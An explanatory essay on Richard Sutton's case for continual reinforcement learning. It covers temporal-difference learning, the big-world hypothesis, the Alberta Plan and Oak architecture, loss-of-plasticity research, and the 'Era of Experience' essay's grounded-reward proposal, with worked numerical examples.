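# Richard Sutton's case for continual learning from experience

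## Learning from experience and the big-world hypothesis

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward over time. He developed temporal-difference learning, a way of improving a prediction before its outcome is known. He and Andrew Barto shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, which ACM gave them for laying the field's foundations (ACM, 2025).

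Sutton holds that an intelligent system learns throughout its life from what happens when it acts. The best-known AI systems of the 2020s mostly work differently. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers set those weights by training it to predict human text, usually followed by other kinds of training, and then release it with the weights fixed. Sutton expects such systems to lose out to systems that keep learning while in use. Researchers call this continual learning, a phrase he finds faintly absurd. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview with him and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, he said that "all learning is continual" and that nobody used to need the adjective.

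### The stream and the agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of reward. It receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a reward (a single number) together with the next observation. This repeats for the agent's whole life. Sutton calls this stream of observations, actions and rewards "experience". The reward can be whatever suits the case. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave the examples of winning for a chess player and nuts for a squirrel, and he thought that a growing understanding of the environment should probably count too.

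Sutton also thinks that knowledge is about the stream of experience. On this view, knowing something means being able to predict which events follow which, or what will happen after a given action. An agent can check such predictions against what happens next, so it can keep learning without a teacher.

Sutton's standard agent has four parts. A perception component turns observations into a state, the agent's sense of where it is now. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from that state. A value function predicts how much reward will follow from a state. A transition model predicts what state and reward will follow an action. The model need not be about physics. Sutton's example was his listener's knowledge of how to get from California to Edmonton. In a modern system all four parts would be neural networks, and learning would mean changing their weights.

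Somebody starting a new job learns the clients' preferences, the company's habits and much else. Patel doubted that reward, a single number received now and then, could carry enough information to teach all of this. Sutton answered that reward trains only some of the agent's parts. The transition model learns from everything the agent senses, and reward is "a small, crucial part" of what it has to predict.

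Reward supplies a standard for judging actions. Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Sutton argues that without a goal, no action is better than another, and a system merely behaves. His criticism of LLMs starts from this definition.

### Temporal-difference learning

Rewards often come late. A chess player gets no reward until the game ends, after perhaps forty moves, some good and some terrible. Temporal-difference learning deals with the delay by using each prediction to correct the one before it.

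Say that a win brings a reward of 1 and anything else brings 0, so that the value of a position is the agent's estimate of its chance of winning from there. The agent values its current position at 0.5. It moves, the opponent replies, and it now faces a position that it values at 0.7. No reward has arrived yet. The temporal-difference error is the reward received plus the new value minus the old one:

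0 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

The agent then shifts the old value by a fraction of that error. With a step size of 0.1, the value of the earlier position becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52. (Where a task has no natural end, researchers usually multiply the new value by a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.)

The same error trains the policy. In the account Sutton gave Patel, capturing a piece raises the player's predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. He thinks a founder who will see no money for ten years learns the same way, from each sign that the company has become more likely to succeed.

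The 0.7 is itself a guess, but the result of the game eventually corrects such guesses. If the agent valued the last position before checkmate at 0.9 and then wins, the error is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Over many games, these corrections spread back towards the opening. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon learned this way in the early 1990s and played at the level of the best humans. Nothing in the procedure marks a point where learning should stop, since every step yields an error, even after someone has declared the training finished.

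### The bitter lesson

Outside his own field, Sutton is best known for a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). In it he looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to computation getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the computing power available to them were constant, in which case building in what people know about chess or speech is one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it (search and learning) overtake those that cannot.

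People often take this for hostility to prior knowledge. Sutton told his Sequoia interviewers that nothing in principle stops a system from starting with what people know and learning from there; his complaint is that in practice researchers who are fond of the existing knowledge end up neglecting the learning. Nor does he treat the lesson as a law. It is, he said to Patel, an observation about one period of seventy years, and the next seventy need not follow it. (Whether LLMs are an example of the lesson or a violation of it is a dispute of its own.)

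So the historical pattern alone cannot support Sutton's forecast, and he needs a reason to expect it to continue. The same essay begins to give one. He argues that ideas such as space, objects and other agents belong to an outside world whose complexity is "endless". He concludes that designers should stop building in these ideas and build in only the methods that can find good approximations to them.

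### The big-world hypothesis

That idea had circulated in Alberta for years before Javed and Sutton wrote it up in a 2024 workshop paper, "The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence". The hypothesis is that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it, so the agent must rely on approximations and keep revising them. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), Sutton's twelve-step research programme, had already placed its agents in "a vastly more complex world".

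The argument begins with the fact that the world contains many other agents, some as complex as the learner. Javed argues that even the two largest systems in existence could not hold complete models of each other, since each would need all of its capacity to do so and has other uses for that capacity. Rough models can still be useful. People predict each other tolerably well every day with crude models that often need correcting, and Sutton takes roughly the same view of knowledge in general.

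If the world is that large, no agent can store the right action or prediction for every state it might meet. It must approximate, and Sutton expects the approximations to be severe. Because an agent is in only one part of the world at a time, it does better to keep learning, fitting its limited capacity to that part rather than spreading it over places it may never visit. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about a particular firm and its clients, and Sutton doubts that anyone could have built in that knowledge beforehand. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which connects the hypothesis with philosophical work on perception as a form of action, adds that a very big world looks to a small agent as if it is always changing.

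The last step depends on more than the world's size, though. The agent also has to stay in one part of the world long enough to benefit from fitting to it, as a small example shows.

Suppose an agent must predict a number that is +1 for 100 steps, then −1 for 100 steps, and so on in alternation. If it must give the same answer forever, its best choice is 0, with a mean squared error of 1. If it instead uses a single adjustable weight as its prediction, and moves that weight a tenth of the way towards each number it sees, it can do better. Its error is almost 2 just after a switch but shrinks by a tenth at every step, so the mean squared error over a full cycle is about 0.21. Researchers use the term tracking for this process of following the current answer without settling on a final one.

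A third agent has no adjustable weight. Its fixed rule is to predict the last value it saw, and it is wrong by 2 once every hundred steps, which gives an average squared error of 0.04. It adapts better than the learner does, purely through memory.

| Mean squared error | 100-step phases | A switch at every step | 100-step phases with random noise (variance 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
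| One weight, step size 0.1 | 0.21 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Repeat the last value | 0.04 | 4 | 2.04 |

When the number flips at every step, tracking is worse than the fixed guess, because the number has changed again by the time the agent adjusts. With this step size, each phase must last about eleven steps for tracking to break even. If the values are noisy, the rule that copies the last value also copies its noise, so the slow weight does better. But a fixed rule that averaged the last several values would also smooth out noise, again without changing a weight. And a weight with a step size of 1 just stores the last value. So the example supports tracking over a permanent answer, but it doesn't show whether the tracking has to happen in the weights. Sutton thinks that in a continual learner new information "just goes into the weights", which matters a good deal for the question of what LLMs can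 do with the text in front of them.

Sutton has long been interested in tracking, in which a learner keeps adapting instead of converging on a fixed answer. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm even when the world's rules stay the same. They demonstrated this on a toy task, the Black and White problem, and made the same point with a temporal-difference learner for computer Go. They also found that adjusting step sizes from experience has a dramatic long-term effect when the learner tracks, but only a small effect on a comparable problem where it converges.

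### Would a bigger agent still need to learn?

If the problem is that the agent is too small, an obvious solution is to make it bigger. Bigger networks have been the main source of progress in machine learning for years, and for any particular benchmark one can imagine a network large enough to learn the whole solution and then stop learning.

Researchers who study continual learning have often ruled out scaling as a way around this problem by capping how much data the agent may store, how complex its network may be or how much energy it may use. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such caps are arbitrary and forbid scaling even though it works. They instead make the agent part of the environment, so that however large the agent grows, the environment is still larger.

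To make this exact, Lewandowski and colleagues define a kind of environment that can carry out any computation and in which every part changes according to the same local rule. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that can simulate any computer. Each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a world, with some cells for input, some for output, and others holding its internal state. They prove that, for the agent, the rest of the world behaves like the standard problem of reinforcement learning with incomplete observations. They also prove that there is always some behaviour the agent cannot achieve, because it has only finitely many internal states.

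They still need something for the agent to pursue, and they propose a quantity called interactivity. Write K for the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The interactivity of an agent is

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent scores close to zero if it repeats one action forever, because its future is simple even without knowledge of its past, or if it acts at random, because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score highly, an agent must behave in a way that is complex in itself but predictable from its past. The highest score an agent can reach has upper and lower bounds that grow with its capacity, so a bigger agent can always use its extra capacity.

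No program can compute K in general, so for an agent that learns, the paper uses prediction errors instead. It compares two copies of the agent's value function, which here predicts the agent's own future observations and actions. One copy is frozen and the other keeps learning. Interactivity is then roughly the frozen copy's squared temporal-difference errors minus the learning copy's. From this the paper derives its central theorem, that an agent that maximises interactivity is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar et al., 2024) had earlier called for a simulated environment in which both hold.

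The theorem answers less of the objection than it appears to. If the value function stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score immediately becomes zero, so the goal requires learning by definition. The theorem doesn't show that an agent with another goal, such as winning at chess or keeping a building warm, must keep learning. The world may be far larger than such an agent, while the part that matters for its task is not. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest a connection to other goals, which they label speculation: an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including ordinary reward-seeking. The proof for finite automata is also limited because it counts an agent as having stopped learning only if its *entire* internal state, including memory, is frozen. By that definition, the agent that repeats the last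 value has not stopped learning, although its rule never changes.

Their experiments simplify the problem further by removing the outside environment. The agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear value function learns to predict them. At every step, the policy plans ten actions ahead and adjusts itself to produce a sequence that the value function would predict poorly if frozen but better if it kept learning. Policies built from several purely linear layers were able to keep producing such sequences. Their actions settled into a slowly shifting wave, which a linear predictor can follow only briefly before it must relearn. Adding layers raised the score considerably, and widening them raised it a little.

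Policies with ReLU units, a simple nonlinear element common in modern networks, collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. This is a concern for anyone hoping to build a continual learner from standard parts, and the paper connects it with loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. But the networks had at most four layers, and the training method had to pass its corrections through the equivalent of forty, which may account for some of the instability, according to the paper. The experiment gives a reason to worry about nonlinear networks under this particular objective, but little evidence about how large a real agent must be before it no longer needs to keep learning.

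### Synthetic data and simulators

Sutton concludes from the big-world hypothesis that LLM companies are wrong to turn to synthetic data, meaning training data that a program or another model generates, as human text runs short. Many AI developers would reject this conclusion. When Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital asked him whether using synthetic data counted as a general method that exploits computation, he said no and called it "a big mistake".

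Javed objected that synthetic data depends on human judgment. Anybody can write a program that generates data, much of it harmful, so someone has to decide which data is worth training on. Huang suggested selecting data by measuring whether it improves the model. Javed responded by asking who would produce the data if all the engineers at the large companies went on holiday. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He argued that the drone could learn this from its own flights, but that human experts would have to work out what synthetic data for the task should look like before anyone could generate it, even if they could simulate fifty universes. His argument assumes that people make these decisions, so it weakens to the extent that AI systems learn to write and test their own training data.

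Sutton's objection would still apply after that change, because it concerns size. A program that generates data is small, so the world it produces is small too. Sutton said that any simulation of the world is "microscopic". It will leave out the wear in a robot's motors, and it will certainly leave out what is going on in other people's minds, which is what he most wanted to know about as he sat across from two investors.

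Huang then said that, as she understood it, the newest self-driving car companies train their systems mainly in simulation, adjust them afterwards for real roads, and do well. Javed did not dispute that this works, but asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator. They would have trained a car in it, found that its behaviour did not carry over well enough to the street, fixed the simulator and tried again, perhaps several times. He argued that the engineers were learning from the real world and passing on what they learned through the simulator, and asked why the agent should not learn from the real world directly. Sutton added that something unexpected will happen anyway once the car is on the road.

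This is a good reply about cost, and about the many tasks for which nobody will ever hire such a team. It is also a partial concession, because if a hand-built simulator can produce a car that drives well, then a microscopic model is sometimes large enough, as long as it contains what matters for the task. Sutton exempts mathematics and board games, where the rules are known and the agent has no model of the world to learn.

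Neither man opposes simulation itself. Javed said that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", by which he meant the agent's learned transition model. The agent can practise inside this model and correct it as soon as a prediction fails, whereas errors in a simulator built by engineers remain until one of them notices.

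## The Alberta Plan and the Oak architecture

In 2022 Sutton and two colleagues at the University of Alberta, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, described how they planned to build an agent that makes its own simulator and keeps correcting it. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* covers five to ten years of basic research in twelve steps, and the eleventh step is a design called Oak.

The Alberta Plan makes four commitments. One is to ordinary experience, which means that the agent has only its observations and rewards, without special training sets, human assistance or access to the inner workings of its world. Another is to temporal uniformity, which means that the agent's algorithms treat every moment the same. If the agent learns, it learns on every time step, and if it plans, it plans on every time step, so there is no separate training phase. The Alberta Plan describes temporal uniformity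 as partly a self-imposed discipline and allows that it may sometimes be better to break it.

The Alberta Plan also commits to taking computation seriously, which means heeding the bitter lesson. It also means counting the time an agent spends thinking, because "sometimes it is better to act fast than to act well". The remaining commitment is to study environments that contain other intelligent agents, who may change their behaviour in response to the agent's actions.

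The plan's base agent has the four parts described earlier (perception, policy, value function and transition model), though it may have several policies and value functions at once, some aimed at things other than reward. Perception, the policies and the value functions must finish their work within each time step. Planning, in which the agent predicts outcomes with the transition model and evaluates them with the value functions, runs in the background and may take many time steps. The agent can delay acting while it plans, as a chess player does when she waits until she is sure of her move. The Alberta Plan describes perception as the least understood of the four parts.

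Steps 1 and 2 deal with supervised learning, where the system sees the right answer after each prediction. The system works first with a fixed set of inputs and then with new features that it must find itself. Steps 3 to 6 apply the same methods to predicting and controlling a continuing stream of experience. Steps 7 to 9 add planning and a first complete prototype. This prototype can model only one action at a time, and The Alberta Plan predicts that it will be "weak and limited in many ways". Steps 10 and 11 let the agent plan in longer stretches of behaviour. In Step 12, intelligence amplification, the agent helps a person or another agent make better decisions.

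This order puts the hardest problems first, in the simplest setting where they arise. Sutton has called the plan a retreat for that reason, according to *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's report on one of his talks.

### A step size for every weight

The system in Step 1 predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. After each prediction it sees the right answer and corrects every weight:

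new weight = old weight + step size × error × input

The error is the right answer minus the prediction. Most learning systems have one overall step size, which an engineer picks. In the Alberta Plan every weight has its own, and the system learns it. (The plan also rescales each input by running estimates of its mean and spread, which the example below leaves out.)

Suppose a commuter's phone predicts the length of a bus journey from two inputs. One is always 1, and its weight holds the usual journey time. The other is 1 only when there are roadworks, and its weight holds the extra delay. One day there are roadworks and the journey takes two minutes longer than predicted, so the error is 2. If the roadworks weight has a step size of 0.1, it moves by 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2. If the usual-time weight has a step size of 0.001, it moves by only 0.002, so the phone's prediction is almost unchanged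 once the roadworks are gone. If both weights had a step size of 0.1, the roadworks would have shifted the usual time by 0.2 minutes.

A small step size protects a weight from being disturbed, but it also makes the weight slow to correct. If the bus company permanently changes the route, a weight with a step size of 0.001 needs 693 journeys to move halfway to its new correct value, while one with a step size of 0.1 needs seven. So the step size has to grow again when something that used to be stable starts to change. As a human example, Javed told the Sequoia Capital interviewers that people who lose their sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but can learn to over two or three years by watching their feet.

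In 1992 Sutton published IDBD, a method for learning the step sizes, and *Learning to Forget* (2026) sets it out step by step. The method keeps a trace of each weight's recent changes and multiplies it by the current error, the input and a small constant. It then adds the result to the logarithm of the step size. The step size grows if the error is still pushing the weight in the direction it has recently moved, because the weight has been moving too slowly. If the pushes keep reversing, the weight is probably responding to noise, and its step size shrinks. With an error of 2, an input of 1, a trace of 0.5 and a constant of 0.05, the step size grows by about 5%.

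Adam and RMSProp, the methods most deep-learning engineers use, also adjust each weight's step size separately. But they do it by scaling each correction by the size of recent ones, a rule of thumb called normalisation. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (Degris, Javed and colleagues, 2024), which Sutton co-wrote, objects that this ignores how the adjustment affects the learner's overall objective. The paper treats step sizes as a way of deciding what knowledge to keep and what to forget.

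### Replacing unused units

No choice of step sizes will help if the system lacks the right inputs. Suppose the bus is late only when it rains on a school day. Separate weights for rain and for school days cannot express that, so the system needs a new feature that combines the two. Step 2 addresses how a system with limited room for features should invent new ones and decide which old ones to drop.

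Sutton doubts that gradient descent, the usual method of making small changes that reduce the error, can find useful features on its own. He told Sequoia Capital that it is slow because it moves only in directions already known to help. He wants the system to also propose new features at random and keep those that turn out useful. A neural network starts with this kind of variety because its initial weights are random, but training gradually removes it.

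Continual backpropagation, which his group first described in 2021, keeps adding more. It trains the network in the ordinary way and also keeps a running score for every unit:

score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

Every so often, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score fresh random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb the network's predictions. This also gives the new unit a score of zero, so the algorithm doesn't replace it for a set number of updates, which gives it time to become useful. Replacement is slow. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 updates.

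Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) provide the main evidence for the method in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a *Nature* paper with Sutton as last author. They paired 1,000 classes of photographs to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. On each task, a network trained on 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder, so a decline in accuracy meant the network was getting worse at learning. The networks classified up to 88% of the images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task none did much better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

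In another test, an 18-layer network learned to recognise 100 classes of object, five more at a time. After each addition, the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The first network initially benefited from its earlier training, but it began to fall behind after 40 classes, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. With continual backpropagation, it didn't fall behind and finished with an accuracy of 76.13%.

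They also trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode, although its surroundings had not changed. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it kept improving for all 50 million steps.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent. Their results are somewhat mixed. On the paired photographs, a penalty on large weights, which involves no randomness, was enough to keep a network learning for 5,000 tasks. But the 18-layer network had such a penalty from the start and still lost plasticity.

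Later work has made the problem look less general. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, point out that the standard tests switch abruptly from one task to the next. They gave a network images of digits with random labels, and drew new labels for each task. When the labels changed all at once, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When each set of labels blended into the next in fifty small stages, accuracy stayed close to perfect. They suggest that existing tests may exaggerate the problem, since word meanings and much else in the real world change gradually. Abrupt change can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ant collapsed on a floor whose friction never changed. (Its own behaviour did change, and with it the data it learned from.)

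Liu and Mou also tried a related method that resets inactive units. It helped somewhat on images but did poorly on text with a small transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. They cite earlier work suggesting that this is because units in transformers rarely become completely inactive. Spectral regularisation, a 2025 method that limits how strongly a layer can stretch its input, performed well on their text tasks but inconsistently on images.

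Continual backpropagation has had mixed results in robotics. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that adding it to a standard algorithm generally brought no improvement on a set of simulated robot tasks. The paper's explanation is that these agents could still learn well enough but struggled to retain what they had learned. The scoring rule also does not suit every network. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) uses units whose output levels off at a maximum, so the researchers changed the rule to favour units that still had room to change.

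### Is forgetting curable?

Catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity are separate problems. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new, as when learning Spanish ruins its French. Loss of plasticity is a decline in the ability to learn, so that after enough languages the network can no longer learn a new one. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed said that updating a whole model on a single new example damages what the model already knew. Sutton identified this problem as catastrophic forgetting and called it "totally curable".

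The *Nature* experiments cannot support that claim, because they did not measure forgetting. In the paired-photograph experiment, the researchers tested each network only on the task it had just learned. In the 100-class experiment, they kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not affect the results.

Continual backpropagation might even make forgetting worse in some cases. Its scoring rule multiplies a unit's past contributions by 0.99 at every update, so a contribution from 1,000 updates ago counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its original weight. If a network has trained only on Spanish for a long time, a unit that matters only for French could therefore score low and be among the first replaced.

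The claim depends mostly on step sizes. Sutton proposes learning a separate step size for every weight, so that most of the network barely changes when a new example arrives, and combining this with the random search for new features. The bus example shows why this could work, but it is an easy case because each weight has one clear function. In a deep network, a single weight contributes to many predictions, and a step size that is right for one may be wrong for another. Sutton also rules out the most common remedy, storing old examples and mixing them with new ones, because he wants the agent to learn from each moment as it comes.

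Sutton said he hopes to have the combined method working "in the next couple years". Javed added that developers couldn't simply apply it to an existing LLM. They would have to train a new model from scratch so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else. The mechanism is plausible and works on small problems, but "totally curable" is still a forecast.

### From a feature to a plan

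If continual deep learning worked, the agent could keep its transition model up to date. Steps 10 and 11 are about what that model should predict.

A household robot, for example, might get reward for bringing people hot drinks. One of its features is a number that is high when the water in the kettle is boiling, and this feature ranks among the most useful. The robot therefore creates a subtask of reaching a state where the water is boiling. Ordinary rewards still count along the way, so boiling the water but flooding the kitchen is not a good solution.

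The robot learns an option by practising the subtask. An option is a way of behaving that lasts many steps and has a rule for when it ends. Here the option is to fill the kettle, switch it on and wait for it to boil. The robot then learns a model of the option, which predicts the state of the kitchen when the option ends and the total reward collected along the way.

The robot can now plan with the option as a single move. Suppose the model predicts a reward of −1 for the time and electricity, and the value function gives the resulting state, with boiling water ready, a value of 6, for a total of 5. Fetching tea from a café would bring a reward of −4 and lead to a state worth 7, for a total of 3, so the robot boils the kettle. It has compared the two without imagining every movement of its arm. The Alberta Plan calls this sequence STOMP, for subtask, option, model and planning.

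In Step 10 these structures only accumulate, whereas Oak also keeps assessing whether each one is useful and discards those that aren't. If the household installs a boiling-water tap, the kettle option stops appearing in the robot's best plans. Oak then deletes the option, its model and its subtask, and uses the space for a subtask based on another feature. It can also blend options, as a pianist plays several notes in a chord. Javed compares the abstractions that should result with the private vocabulary of elite athletes, who often distinguish parts of a movement that nobody else has a name for.

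It is hard to tell which subtasks are useless, because a new subtask can't improve any plan until the agent has learned first its option and then the option's model. Good and bad subtasks will therefore look alike for a long time. Continual backpropagation deals with the same problem by protecting new units for a fixed number of updates. The Alberta Plan gives no such rule for subtasks, and it describes its last steps as less concrete than the others.

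### Has anyone learned a model and planned with it?

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI still cannot learn a model and then plan with it. Setting aside systems that start with the rules, such as AlphaGo, he said there are "no instances" of it, though he allowed that someone might come up with a strange counterexample.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, is a famous example of a system that plans with a learned model. David Silver, Sutton's former student, helped to build it. MuZero learns three functions. The first turns what the system observes into a hidden state, a list of numbers whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third predicts which moves are promising and how good the position is. MuZero plans by searching through the futures that these functions predict. It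 matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, even though AlphaZero had the rules to search with and MuZero did not. It also set a new record on a set of 57 Atari games.

Taken literally, Sutton's remark is wrong. His own Dyna, from around 1990, also learned a model and planned with it in small mazes, and Step 8 of the Alberta Plan builds on Dyna.

Javed immediately offered a narrower version, that nobody has done it "with self-discovered abstractions". He said existing models predict the next second or millisecond, which is not how people think ahead. This version is much more accurate. MuZero's model advances one action at a time, so it would have to plan making tea as a very long series of small movements. It does learn its own abstract description of a situation, since its designers don't specify what the hidden state should contain, but it has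 no options and so no abstraction over time. It also learned in a separate training phase, partly by replaying stored games. MuZero shows that the one-step planning of Step 8 can work very well when the tasks are fixed games, but it doesn't test Steps 10 and 11.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, their "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

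Javed says that this is impossible with current technology, since merely holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton argues in support that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. At that rate, efficiency improves only tenfold in five years, so the early end of Javed's range requires an agent that runs on 200 watts now. Javed believes that the right algorithm could already run a trillion-parameter agent on less than 2,000 watts, but he and Sutton have not shown one running on close to that little power.

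The lab's first research post concerns Step 1. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, it introduces NetworkIDBD, which adapts Sutton's 1992 method to neural networks. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned a real pattern hidden among irrelevant signals, while standard gradient descent fit the noise. The 1992 method was for linear systems, so the result is useful if it holds in large networks. It does not show that a network can remember old skills while learning new ones, and by December 2026 Oak Lab had not presented a working Oak agent.

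Sutton does not claim that anyone could build such an agent today. According to the blogger galtay's summary of his 2025 talk on Oak, he considered inadequate learning algorithms the biggest bottleneck. A year later he told Sequoia Capital that Step 2 was almost the most important step, because it would unlock everything else, and that for the whole design "we have a vision and inklings". Javed warned that results on the new path will almost certainly get worse before they get better, and said this is why large companies with products to sell won't take it. He may be right, but if so, a few years of poor results would not show whether the approach is failing.

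In 2022 Sutton put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, and expected it to rise quickly after that as computing got cheaper. The Alberta Plan's five-to-ten-year period ends between 2027 and 2032.

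## The essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" and the safety objection

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), Sutton and David Silver, who was then at Google DeepMind and had led its work on the Go program AlphaGo, argued that the whole field would soon have to turn to agents that learn by acting. In their view, developers have already used most of the human text that could improve a strong LLM, or soon will. More such text would not contain theorems nobody has proved or drugs nobody has found. An agent that acts and observes the results can produce new data, and the data improves as the agent does. By contrast, an agent would soon learn all it could from a fixed procedure for generating data, which is close to Sutton's complaint about synthetic data.

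Silver and Sutton say only that imitation "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman ability in important fields. That is a fairly modest claim, because by 2025 no leading LLM learned by imitation alone. They welcome the move beyond pure imitation as an early sign of the change they predict, and they think today's technology is a good enough base for that change. This is a friendlier view of LLMs than the one Sutton gave Patel five months later.

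### Three eras

Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into eras. In the era of simulation, agents mastered Go, poker and StarCraft II inside simulators with a clear reward. Some discovered new strategies, and AlphaZero's changed how people play chess and Go. But the methods did not carry over from closed games to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, LLMs gained enormous breadth but lacked the earlier agents' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The era of experience is supposed to combine that ability with the breadth of LLMs.

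Silver and Sutton expect agents in the era of experience to differ from chatbots in four ways. An agent will live in one long stream of experience, so a health assistant could follow a user's sleep and diet through wearable devices for months and adjust its advice. It will act on the world through code, computer interfaces and laboratory instruments as well as through conversation. Its rewards will come from the measured consequences of its actions. It will plan by predicting those consequences, using whatever internal language works best.

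Silver and Sutton argue from history that an agent should not be tied to human ways of thinking. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an agent without that contact with the world would become an echo chamber for existing knowledge.

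In a footnote, "Welcome to the Era of Experience" counts any adaptation from experience as reinforcement learning, including in-context learning, where the weights stay fixed. Sutton is usually less permissive on this point.

### What AlphaProof shows

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so that a computer can check every step. It started with about a hundred thousand proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checker, a thousand for every human one. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Silver and Sutton describe as a first for any program. (A second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry.)

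An agent can go well beyond its human examples in a field that has a proof checker. The checker works quickly, uses little compute, and rejects false proofs. A valid proof is also exactly what the mathematician wanted, provided that somebody stated the theorem correctly. Few other fields have a comparable way to check results.

Biology is a good contrast. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before they had published the answer, he put the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Penadés could recognise the right answer only because his team had already done the laboratory work. If an agent needed as many trials as AlphaProof generated proofs, and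 each trial took a day, a thousand laboratories working in parallel would need about 274 years.

A better learner would need fewer trials, and Silver and Sutton expect agents to run simulations and plan with a learned transition model. We can't infer from AlphaProof how much these methods would reduce the number of trials, or what happens when the reward only roughly matches what people want, as it usually does outside mathematics.

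### From ratings to grounded rewards

When developers train an LLM on human ratings, the rater usually judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert rating a cake recipe reads it and guesses how the cake will taste. Silver and Sutton want a grounded reward, one measured from the consequences of the action. A person can still supply that reward by baking the cake, eating it and reporting whether it was tasty.

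"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that rating an agent's actions before seeing their results limits what the agent can discover. If an agent suggests a cake recipe with mayonnaise, an expert may mark it down before anyone bakes it, and the agent will never find out that the cake is good. The essay adds that the world offers many signals that need no rater, such as exam results, profit, energy consumption and "likes".

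No single signal would make an assistant do whatever its user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a two-level scheme in which the user's feedback adjusts a reward function and the agent maximises the reward it currently gives. The function could be a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs one number.

Suppose a user asks the agent to improve her fitness. The reward function selects relevant measurements, such as steps and sleep, and initially gives one point per thousand steps and half a point per hour of sleep. If the agent gets her to run before dawn, she takes 14,000 steps and sleeps five hours, which scores 16.5. If it suggests a lunchtime walk, she takes 9,000 steps and sleeps eight hours, which scores 13, so the agent learns to recommend the run.

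After a week she reports that she is exhausted. The upper level treats this as evidence that the reward function is wrong and raises the reward for sleep to three points an hour. The run now scores 29 and the walk 33, so the agent recommends the walk instead. Her tracker supplies data all day and she only has to comment now and then, which is why Silver and Sutton say a small amount of human data could support a large amount of learning.

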